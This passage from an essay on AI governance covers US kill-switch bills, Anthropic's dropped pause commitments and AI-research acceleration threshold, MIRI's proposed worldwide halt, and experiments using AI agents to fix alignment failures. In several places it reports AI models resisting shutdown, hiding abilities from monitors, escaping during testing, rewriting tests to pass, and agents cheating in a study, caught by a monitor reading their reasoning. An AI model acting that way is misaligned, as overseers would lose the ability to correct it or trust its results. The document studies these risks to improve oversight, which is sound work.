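The most detailed proposal in the United States is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July as H.R. 9917, days after OpenAI disclosed the July incident. It would require AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, or suspend particular accounts. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do any of these things after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

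The bill covers companies that sell access to an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, if they earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary would update these definitions every year. An order would require the Secretary to determine that at least one of these things had happened:

- The AI interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
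- The AI did something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The AI hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- The AI pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to comply in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. The fine for disobeying could be up to $20 million a day. That would be ruinous for a company earning $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. A company earning $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, might find the fine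 cheaper than shutting down, though the government could also take the company to court.

The bill also requires a company to preserve the model and its records when it carries out an order. This lets investigators study what went wrong, but it also means that someone could switch the model back on.

The bill may not cover an AI that escapes during testing, because events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" don't count as incidents. The July break-in involved a model that OpenAI was still testing. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exception ends when an AI escapes. The company could argue that it still applies, and a court might take longer to decide than the emergency would last. Existing policy doesn't fill the gap. DW reported in July that American companies' commitments on checks before release were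 voluntary, didn't require a kill switch, and wouldn't stop a model in testing.

A company would also have up to 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. That deadline is reasonable for an investigation but far too slow for an emergency, so the Secretary would need another way to find out in time.

The imaginary firm in the Brown report might earn too little for the bill to cover it, and the developer that licensed it the model would have no means of stopping the agent. The rules under the bill could require developers to keep a shutdown switch in every copy they license, which would help. But the switch might not work on copies that an AI had made for itself or that someone had stolen.

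In mid-September, Hall reported that the bill was still in committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Other bills, California and Britain

Feldgoise and colleagues' list of recent kill-switch proposals also includes two bills in Congress and an executive order by California's governor, Gavin Newsom. The bills, S. 5417 in the Senate and one introduced in the House by Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican, would lapse in January too. Newsom's order, which he signed on 18 September 2026, doesn't depend on Congress. It is meant to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch.

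On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require developers to install an emergency kill switch, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. He asked for unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single objection can stop. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, so the Senate did not vote on the bill. *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Paul cited the risks and the need to understand the regulation of AI better. A day earlier, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) had described the bill as one of three AI bills in Congress with no timetable for a vote.

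The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in the same month. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) quotes the argument that superintelligences built in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway. This is a good argument against relying on a British switch to prevent extinction, since it couldn't stop an American AI running on American computers, but a weaker argument against having a switch at all. An agent attacking hospitals from a data centre near London would be well within the reach of British law, wherever its developer was based.

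### False alarms

Most alarms about rare events are false, even when the monitoring is good. Suppose a company runs a million agents a day and one of them is dangerous. If its monitor catches 99% of dangerous agents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real one. Shutting down the whole service for each alarm would be unreasonable, but pausing one agent for a few minutes while someone checks it might cause very little disruption.

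This is a strong argument for the narrow switches in the CSET guide. The AI Kill Switch Act takes a similar approach by directing the Secretary to consider a series of steps, much like the ones Yudkowsky designed for his counter. A company might slow the model down, disable one of its abilities or suspend it before shutting it down completely. It might also move customers to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, although the earlier version could have the same fault.

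Narrow switches are less useful if nobody knows how far the problem has spread. As Nitzberg pointed out to Hall, people may have to decide before they have all the information. If officials pause one agent and wait for more evidence, others may spread in the meantime, but shutting down everything may itself cause a disaster. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than people are learning to protect against the risks. If a power company can't run its network without a certain model, shutting that model down could cause a blackout. As such dependence grows, officials will want to be more certain before they act.

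### Abuse

An official who can switch off an AI company could use that power to punish the owners or help a competitor. The AI Kill Switch Act offers some protection, because the Secretary would have to consult other officials, report to Congress and defend the order in court. But the Act's definition of a loss-of-control scenario is very broad. Even a coding agent that rewrote a test to make its program pass would arguably be pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. Because this happens often, a hostile Secretary could probably find a pretext for acting against almost any large AI company.

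Making companies obey first and appeal later adds to the danger, but an emergency power would be useless if every order had to wait for a judge. It would be better to keep the fast procedure and narrow the triggers, for example by requiring evidence of serious harm or a real risk of it before a full shutdown. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when this would be justified.

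Criminals and foreign governments might also try to use the switch, especially if it could remotely stop every hospital's AI system at once. The designers therefore have to let authorized people use it quickly while making it hard for anyone else to use.

### Reluctance to use the switch

Some companies may have a working switch and choose not to use it. Vermeer told Hall that the incentives are "just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown costs the company money and may help its competitors.

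Suppose a company's agent is behaving oddly, and there is a 1% chance that leaving it on will cause $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, so if a shutdown costs $20 million, the company should shut the agent down. But if the company would have to pay for only a tenth of the harm, its expected loss is $10 million, which is less than the cost of the shutdown, so it has a financial reason to leave the agent on. Making companies liable for more of the harm would help, though no company could pay for a catastrophe that destroyed it and everyone else.

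Letting a government order the shutdown takes the decision away from the company that would lose money, but officials have their own reasons to hesitate. Blacking out a region by mistake would be an obvious error, but nobody could be sure that a justified shutdown had prevented a disaster. Officials may also worry about their country falling behind others, a problem only an international agreement could solve.

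Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system". It may help for a company to decide in advance which events will trigger a shutdown, who can order one, and what its customers will use while the model is off.

Governments can practise too. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four exercises at RAND in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what was happening, discuss the options and recommend a response. An exercise like this could show officials which companies they would need to call and whether anyone there would answer at night.

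## Danger thresholds that halt development

Kill switches and power cuts are for an AI that has already started to do harm. A developer could also promise to stop earlier, before it deploys a dangerous model or even before it trains one. In an if-then commitment, the developer names a dangerous ability in advance and states what it will do if a model shows that ability. For example, a company might promise that if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, it won't release the model until it has safeguards that reliably prevent this. If the company can't build the safeguards, it has to pause. The idea resembles Yudkowsky's counter, except that the pause depends on managers keeping their word.

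### Promises made in advance

Holden Karnofsky argues in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that people who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. Someone who expects no danger for 30 years gives up very little by agreeing to an if-then commitment, and a company doesn't have to slow down for dangers its models don't yet pose.

Companies had already begun to make such promises. Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within a year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set danger thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below them.

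A threshold helps only if tests reveal a dangerous ability before the model can do damage with it. Anthropic's first policy therefore required new tests whenever the effective computing power used to train a model had grown fourfold, and it set the warning level somewhat below the level the company considered dangerous.

### What Anthropic promised and what it dropped

Anthropic's first policy sorted models into safety levels, based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required security measures and limits on use. If a model reached a new level before the safeguards for that level were ready, the company promised to pause training more powerful models until they were. The promise didn't depend on what competitors were doing, except in extreme emergencies.

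In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose the ability to do useful safety research. It also said that the thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet some of the strictest requirements alone.

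The first argument wasn't new, since rivals were already a problem in 2023. But Anthropic had hoped that other companies would copy its policy and that governments would eventually make something like it compulsory. By 2026, keeping its promise would be expensive, and there was little sign that anyone else would be bound by a similar one.

The new policy relies more on openness. Anthropic publishes risk reports and a list of safety goals with target dates. One goal in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* was to build an internal system that could find ways round the company's biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. Anthropic set the goal in February with "moderate confidence" and met it in October, ahead of schedule. The company can change its goals and keeps a public record of the changes. On its website, Anthropic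 (2026) calls the whole policy "a voluntary framework".

Publishing a risk report lets outsiders disagree with it. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. The report relied partly on a survey about how staff used the models, and METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions. METR also thought the argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

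### How much AI is speeding up AI research

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the July 2026 version has two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect its models improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the speed-up must plausibly come from AI doing research, rather than from more computers or other resources.

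In August, SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic didn't think it had met this threshold but was less confident than before. The company's private estimate was closer to the threshold than its public wording suggested. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the August risk report said AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2. It considered this more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a figure of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the threshold.

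Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a fuller investigation that METR published on 5 November. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

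The main public evidence is an index that combines the models' scores on many tests. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests. Overall, METR judged the rate to be about 2 on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised it. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

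Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than double the research effort. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, explains that progress comes from larger training runs and better methods. Suppose each normally contributes one unit a year. If computing power grows no faster than before, raising the total from two units to four requires three units from better methods, so researchers have to find them three times as fast. They also need computers to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and progress grows with the square root of each, finding methods three times as fast with the same computers takes nine times the labour (3² = 9). Cotra estimates that it takes four to nine times the labour at the start, and perhaps ten times by now because researchers use up the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

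If that is roughly right, the threshold marks a point at which things may already be moving quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, although Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the process that Yudkowsky's counter was meant to pause.)

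On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its general pace of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what its current models had shown. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company had said the day before that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns where the research is heading. It is sensible for the threshold to count expected progress, because a threshold that required proof might trigger a response too late.

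### What Anthropic did next

Meeting the threshold didn't stop development, because Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several voluntary steps, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists:

- Whenever Anthropic trains a model more capable than existing ones, it will wait 14 days before using that model to help make later ones more capable. It can use the model for safety work straight away.
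- The company will delay pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November until at least January.
- More than 100 technical staff will move to alignment, security and safeguards, in addition to dozens who had already moved.
- The company will release no new frontier models to the general public until it is better at detecting misuse.

Amodei said the last step was meant to let safety and security keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He described the steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. He also said that no particular incident had prompted the training delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

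These steps may delay dangerous AI only briefly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate how much they would delay AI systems that could fully automate AI research. The median estimated delay was about two weeks if Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout. The six-week delay to pretraining pushed dangerous abilities back by only two or three days, because other research would continue in the meantime. Lifland thinks this second figure is slightly too low, and all such forecasts are very uncertain.

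### The charge and the defence

The day before Anthropic's initial public offering, which raised over $81 billion, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the promises Anthropic dropped in February. More than 1,000 people have signed, including Nobel and Turing prize winners, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

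Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's October filing to investors as meaning that it won't slow down on its own, apart from admitting outside evaluators, and that it expects to lose to its rivals without self-improving AI. A company in that position has an obvious reason to avoid declaring that its AI has reached a danger threshold.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that the 14-day wait Anthropic offers for each new generation of models is too short. If six more generations separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, these waits would delay it by only 84 days. Amodei wants the law to require waits of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic won't adopt them alone. Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do.

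In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues in his defence that the risk depends on how developers build AI, and that a careful leading company can get others to follow its example. He tells new recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. He considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so large. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

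If one company halts development, the effect on total risk depends on how others react. Suppose three companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of about 5.9%. If one stops and the others carry on as before, the total falls to about 4%. Stopping fails to reduce the total only if it raises the risk from each of the others to about 3% or more, which could happen if customers, money and staff moved to less careful companies. But stopping could also alarm governments into acting, which would lower the risk from every company. Nobody has good evidence on which effect is larger, so Anthropic's argument is reasonable but much less decisive than it may sound.

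### Who measures, who moves the line

Anthropic chooses the threshold, makes the first measurement and decides what follows. To its credit, it invited METR in and gave it unusually good access. But it also had the right to redact, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company did this to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a real difficulty, because publishing proof that a danger is near could hasten it. It is also a good reason to let government inspectors see what the public can't. Amodei himself now wants compulsory outside testing and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees.

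Even an honest evaluator may not be able to tell whether a company has passed the threshold. A confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold of 2. With errors of about that size, a company that stops only when it is 95% sure it has passed 2 would continue until its estimate reached about 2.6, while one that stops as soon as there is a 5% chance would stop at about 1.5. So a policy needs to state both the threshold and how sure the company must be that it has passed it before stopping. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problem is getting worse, because the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

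The company can also change the threshold. Anthropic put three new versions of its policy into effect in the ten weeks to 8 July 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. Some revision is sensible, because the first thresholds were guesses about systems that didn't yet exist. But a company is most tempted to revise a threshold when it is about to cross it. If a looser threshold needed outside approval, or took effect only after a year, the company could still correct mistakes but couldn't use a revision to avoid a pause that was already due.

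Competition weakens all such promises, because a company that stops bears the losses alone while everyone shares the benefit. Those losses aren't always large. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, and Parekh puts the rise at about 8% in early trading. Investors may have been reassured, or they may have noticed how short the delay was. The rise is weak evidence of how they would react if the company stopped for years.

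Lifland doubts that danger thresholds are currently the best tool, because people can't yet assess the risks well enough to agree on when a model has crossed one. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which is easier to measure. He also wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt at an international deal. One of the deals he suggests comes from MIRI. Yudkowsky once planned to build a seed AI there, but its researchers now work mainly on stopping anyone from building a superintelligence too soon.

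### An off switch for the whole field

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sets out MIRI's "Off Switch and Halt" plan. The off switch is the equipment, laws and institutions that governments would need to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, if they decided to, rather than a device attached to an AI. The halt is a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying the most advanced systems until researchers have good reason to think that work can resume without risking catastrophe. Barnett and Scher think the halt could last decades.

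They would build the off switch first. People who disagree about whether to halt AI development might still agree that humanity should be able to, just as people who expect different things of AI can sign the same if-then commitment. Monitoring advanced AI would also help against terrorism and other threats. But building the off switch is more controversial than they suggest, since governments would have to track chips and inspect data centres long before anyone had agreed to a halt.

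Barnett and Scher compare the plan with three other possible futures. The ratings are their own judgements of the risk in each.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build an off switch and then halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| The US government races to dominate AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies carry on with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
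| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The top row assumes that the halt works, so the comparison is only as reliable as the halt's enforcement. They also acknowledge that a halt is difficult to achieve, delays the benefits of AI and isn't a complete strategy, because someone still has to solve alignment during the halt.

### The proposed agreement

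*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes a halt led by the United States and China, which would try to bring in nearly every other country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

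The agreement limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which is easier to measure than how dangerous the model is. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the agreement would have prohibited training it. People could keep using models that already existed.

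To check compliance, governments would have to know where the chips are. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips, which come from only a few suppliers. Officials would trace sales, require owners to report their chips, watch for unusual power use, inspect suspicious sites and protect whistleblowers. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025). Inspectors would need regular physical access to the chips at first, but tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips might later replace some visits.

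If each chip does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only about two weeks to reach 10²². The limit on cluster size therefore helps enforce the upper threshold fairly well but hardly helps with the lower one.

Limiting the number of training operations isn't enough, because training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² operations, which nobody would monitor, could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ today. Eventually even home computers might be able to train one. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may have cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' progress at the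 usual rate.

The agreement would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or helps people evade the monitoring, while allowing narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments could interview them and watch for signs of secret projects. Inspectors would also check that permitted training used only approved methods, since a new method would suggest someone had broken the ban.

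Enforcement starts with controls on chip exports to countries outside the agreement. If a country tried to build a superintelligence anyway, the members would use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then take other steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. Scher and colleagues don't list these steps, but they compare them to past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements. This is the most dangerous part of the plan, particularly if the country has nuclear weapons or is one of the two leaders.

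The halt would end when conditions were safe enough. That might require an alignment field with years of proven success, a consensus that its methods would work on a superintelligence, and a single development project under international monitoring. The United States and China would have the most influence over the decision to end the halt. As with Anthropic's policy, the parties bound by the threshold could also change it, though each would have a rival watching.

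### Objections to a worldwide halt

Scher and colleagues accept that governments aren't yet willing to sign such an agreement. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and working up to a full halt. Amodei mentions that the White House has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is a small step in that direction. But a hotline requires almost no sacrifice compared with giving up a technology that both countries consider vital to their power.

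The plan also restricts freedom. Officials would track chips and question researchers, powers that an authoritarian government could easily abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence built by a private company might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. This comparison is fair for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who doubts that it is coming, or shares Thorstad's doubts about catastrophe, would be accepting a lot of surveillance for little benefit.

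The same difference affects how people weigh the downsides. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since societies impose strict rules on nuclear power for risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of the AI researchers who answered put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. These are informed guesses about something that has never happened. Amodei is also right that a long halt would lead to deaths by delaying cures.

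A country could also break the agreement openly. Its chips would still exist, so it might train a dangerous model before anyone could stop it. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might give other countries a decade or more of warning, but Scher and colleagues chose to keep the hardware so that people could keep using AI that is already safe. If intelligence agencies suspected a secret project, leaders would have to decide whether to keep waiting or to abandon the halt and start racing, much as Anthropic did when it reconsidered its promise to pause.

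The plan also becomes harder to enforce the longer governments wait. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. They warned that once an AI could do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would require far more intrusive monitoring. If METR is right about how much of Anthropic's acceleration comes from AI, an agreement signed now would probably need those controls from the start.

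## Using AI systems to help align their successors

Boxes, off switches and pauses work as scaffolding only if somebody uses the extra time to solve alignment, and people may be too slow and too few to do it. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Joe Carlsmith gives this as a reason to automate alignment research, since AI systems that nobody yet trusts with power could do much of the research needed to align their successors.

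### From studying contained AIs to employing them

By April 2014 a forum post, *How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely*, had proposed half of this. The post describes a scenario in which a huge government project builds AGIs (artificial general intelligences, or AIs with roughly the range of human abilities) before anyone knows how to make them friendly, but some years before an AI can improve itself explosively. During those years, researchers could keep the AIs in sealed environments and set traps to see whether an AI misbehaves, test how well they can read its thoughts, and check whether its constraints survive when it changes itself. A fail-safe much like Yudkowsky's counter would freeze everything if the code changed too much too quickly.

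Others on the forums wanted the AIs to do the research themselves. One argument was that if 10 to 50 people could solve AI safety within 50 years, a few hundred AIs of about human ability, each running 1,200 times as fast, could do it in under a month, because 50 years of thinking would take them about 15 days. But people would still think at the usual speed, so they would have about 15 days to check 50 years of work.

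OpenAI adopted a version of the idea in July 2023. Its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on large amounts of computing power to work out how to align a superintelligence. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then and aimed to solve the problem within four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team.

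Leike moved to Anthropic and worked on an early test of automated alignment research, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues published in April 2026 as *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, much as people may one day have to train models more capable than themselves. A method scored 0 if the strong model did only as well as the weak one, and 1 if it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. If those two levels were 60% and 80% accuracy, a method that brought the strong model to 79.4% would score 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, nine agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

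### Ten failures that tests can measure

In August 2026 the same line of work moved on to misbehaviour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure. They include deception, power seeking, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), inventing claims that a source doesn't support, and obeying instructions that an outsider has hidden in a document. For each failure, they picked an open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 retrain it:

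1. Four agents read the research literature and write a shared survey.
2. Five other agents work in parallel. Each one chooses a training method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring program reads the code. It rejects methods that copy a stronger model's answers or use the benchmark questions.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scores the result.
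5. All five agents see the score and try again, for up to 48 hours.

The score on each benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes,

(s − b)/(1 − b),

where b is the model's original score and s its new one. A model that goes from 40% to 85% has closed 75% of the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this figure across three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric mean is 0. Chen and colleagues also threw out any method that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions.

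These rules are a sensible defence against Goodhart's law. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that agents working on the full set of benchmarks closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

### The comparison with human researchers

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. All of them had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

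The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, whereas the agents kept the best of about 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities, a fault that a second attempt might have fixed. Picking the best of many noisy scores also inflates the winning score. If 150 methods were all equally good and random error moved each score by about 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high.

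In the deception result, the size of the agents' lead depends on the comparison. The agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers' proposals closed 20% on average. But that compares the winning methods from long searches with typical human proposals. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one, a much smaller lead. Chen and colleagues don't treat any of this as a direct comparison. They suggest having people choose what to measure, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find.

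Thirty runs in which an agent started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which it didn't. Every run had the survey of published research, though, so this doesn't show that human ideas were useless. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one published technique. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, the winning method did much better in later audits of power seeking but worse in audits of sycophancy.

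### How far the fixes carried over

For each failure, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from the agents. The agents' top method beat the original model on all ten. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They reduced the failures in nearly all the audits run with Petri, an open-source tool that puts a model through difficult simulated conversations. Nobody had used these audits to choose the methods, so the results are good evidence that the improvements weren't just luck.

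A model 4.7 times the size of a very small one is still fairly small. In a longer experiment, teams of twelve agents spent a week on each of two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and reduced all ten failures simultaneously.

Another experiment tests the scaffolding claim more directly, because a weaker model worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Chen and colleagues rejected any solution that made the model better at recognising tests or more likely to refuse harmless requests.

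That is impressive, but the stronger model was only slightly ahead, at 158 to 156 on an index of general ability, and it had already had some alignment training. The 65% also comes from the kind of audit the agent was trying to do well on, so it is weaker evidence than the audits of the small models. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements last when developers then train a model heavily on other tasks, as they usually do.

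A monitor found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating because Claude still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but says future models may not.

The blog version of the study is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title is more accurate because it omits "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

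### Choosing between safety proposals

The agents could make progress on these failures because people had already decided what to measure. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), the LessWrong user frmsaul calls such problems "number-go-up tasks" and wants AI to take over as many of them as possible. People would still have to decide which numbers matter. Some questions are also hard to measure, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

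*TASTE*, a benchmark that Baig, Joren and Benton published in August 2026, tests one such skill, telling a good research proposal from a poor one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher felt strongly confident and had scored the two at least 2 points apart. They estimate that researchers who hadn't joined the discussion would choose the same proposal 77% of the time.

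The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal 60% of the time. No other model did clearly better than guessing. Even 60% is barely distinguishable from chance, because guessing on 92 pairs would often give a score 5 points away from 50%. The result is even less certain because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs.

The human figure also needs care because it reflects researchers' judgments after they had discussed the proposals, while the models had no discussion. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. When a reader pointed this out in a LessWrong comment on *TASTE*, one of its authors replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals.

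Some of the models' errors look fixable. Claude Opus 4.6 had written each proposal in answer to a question, and the models often judged a proposal by how well it answered, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs right. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs.

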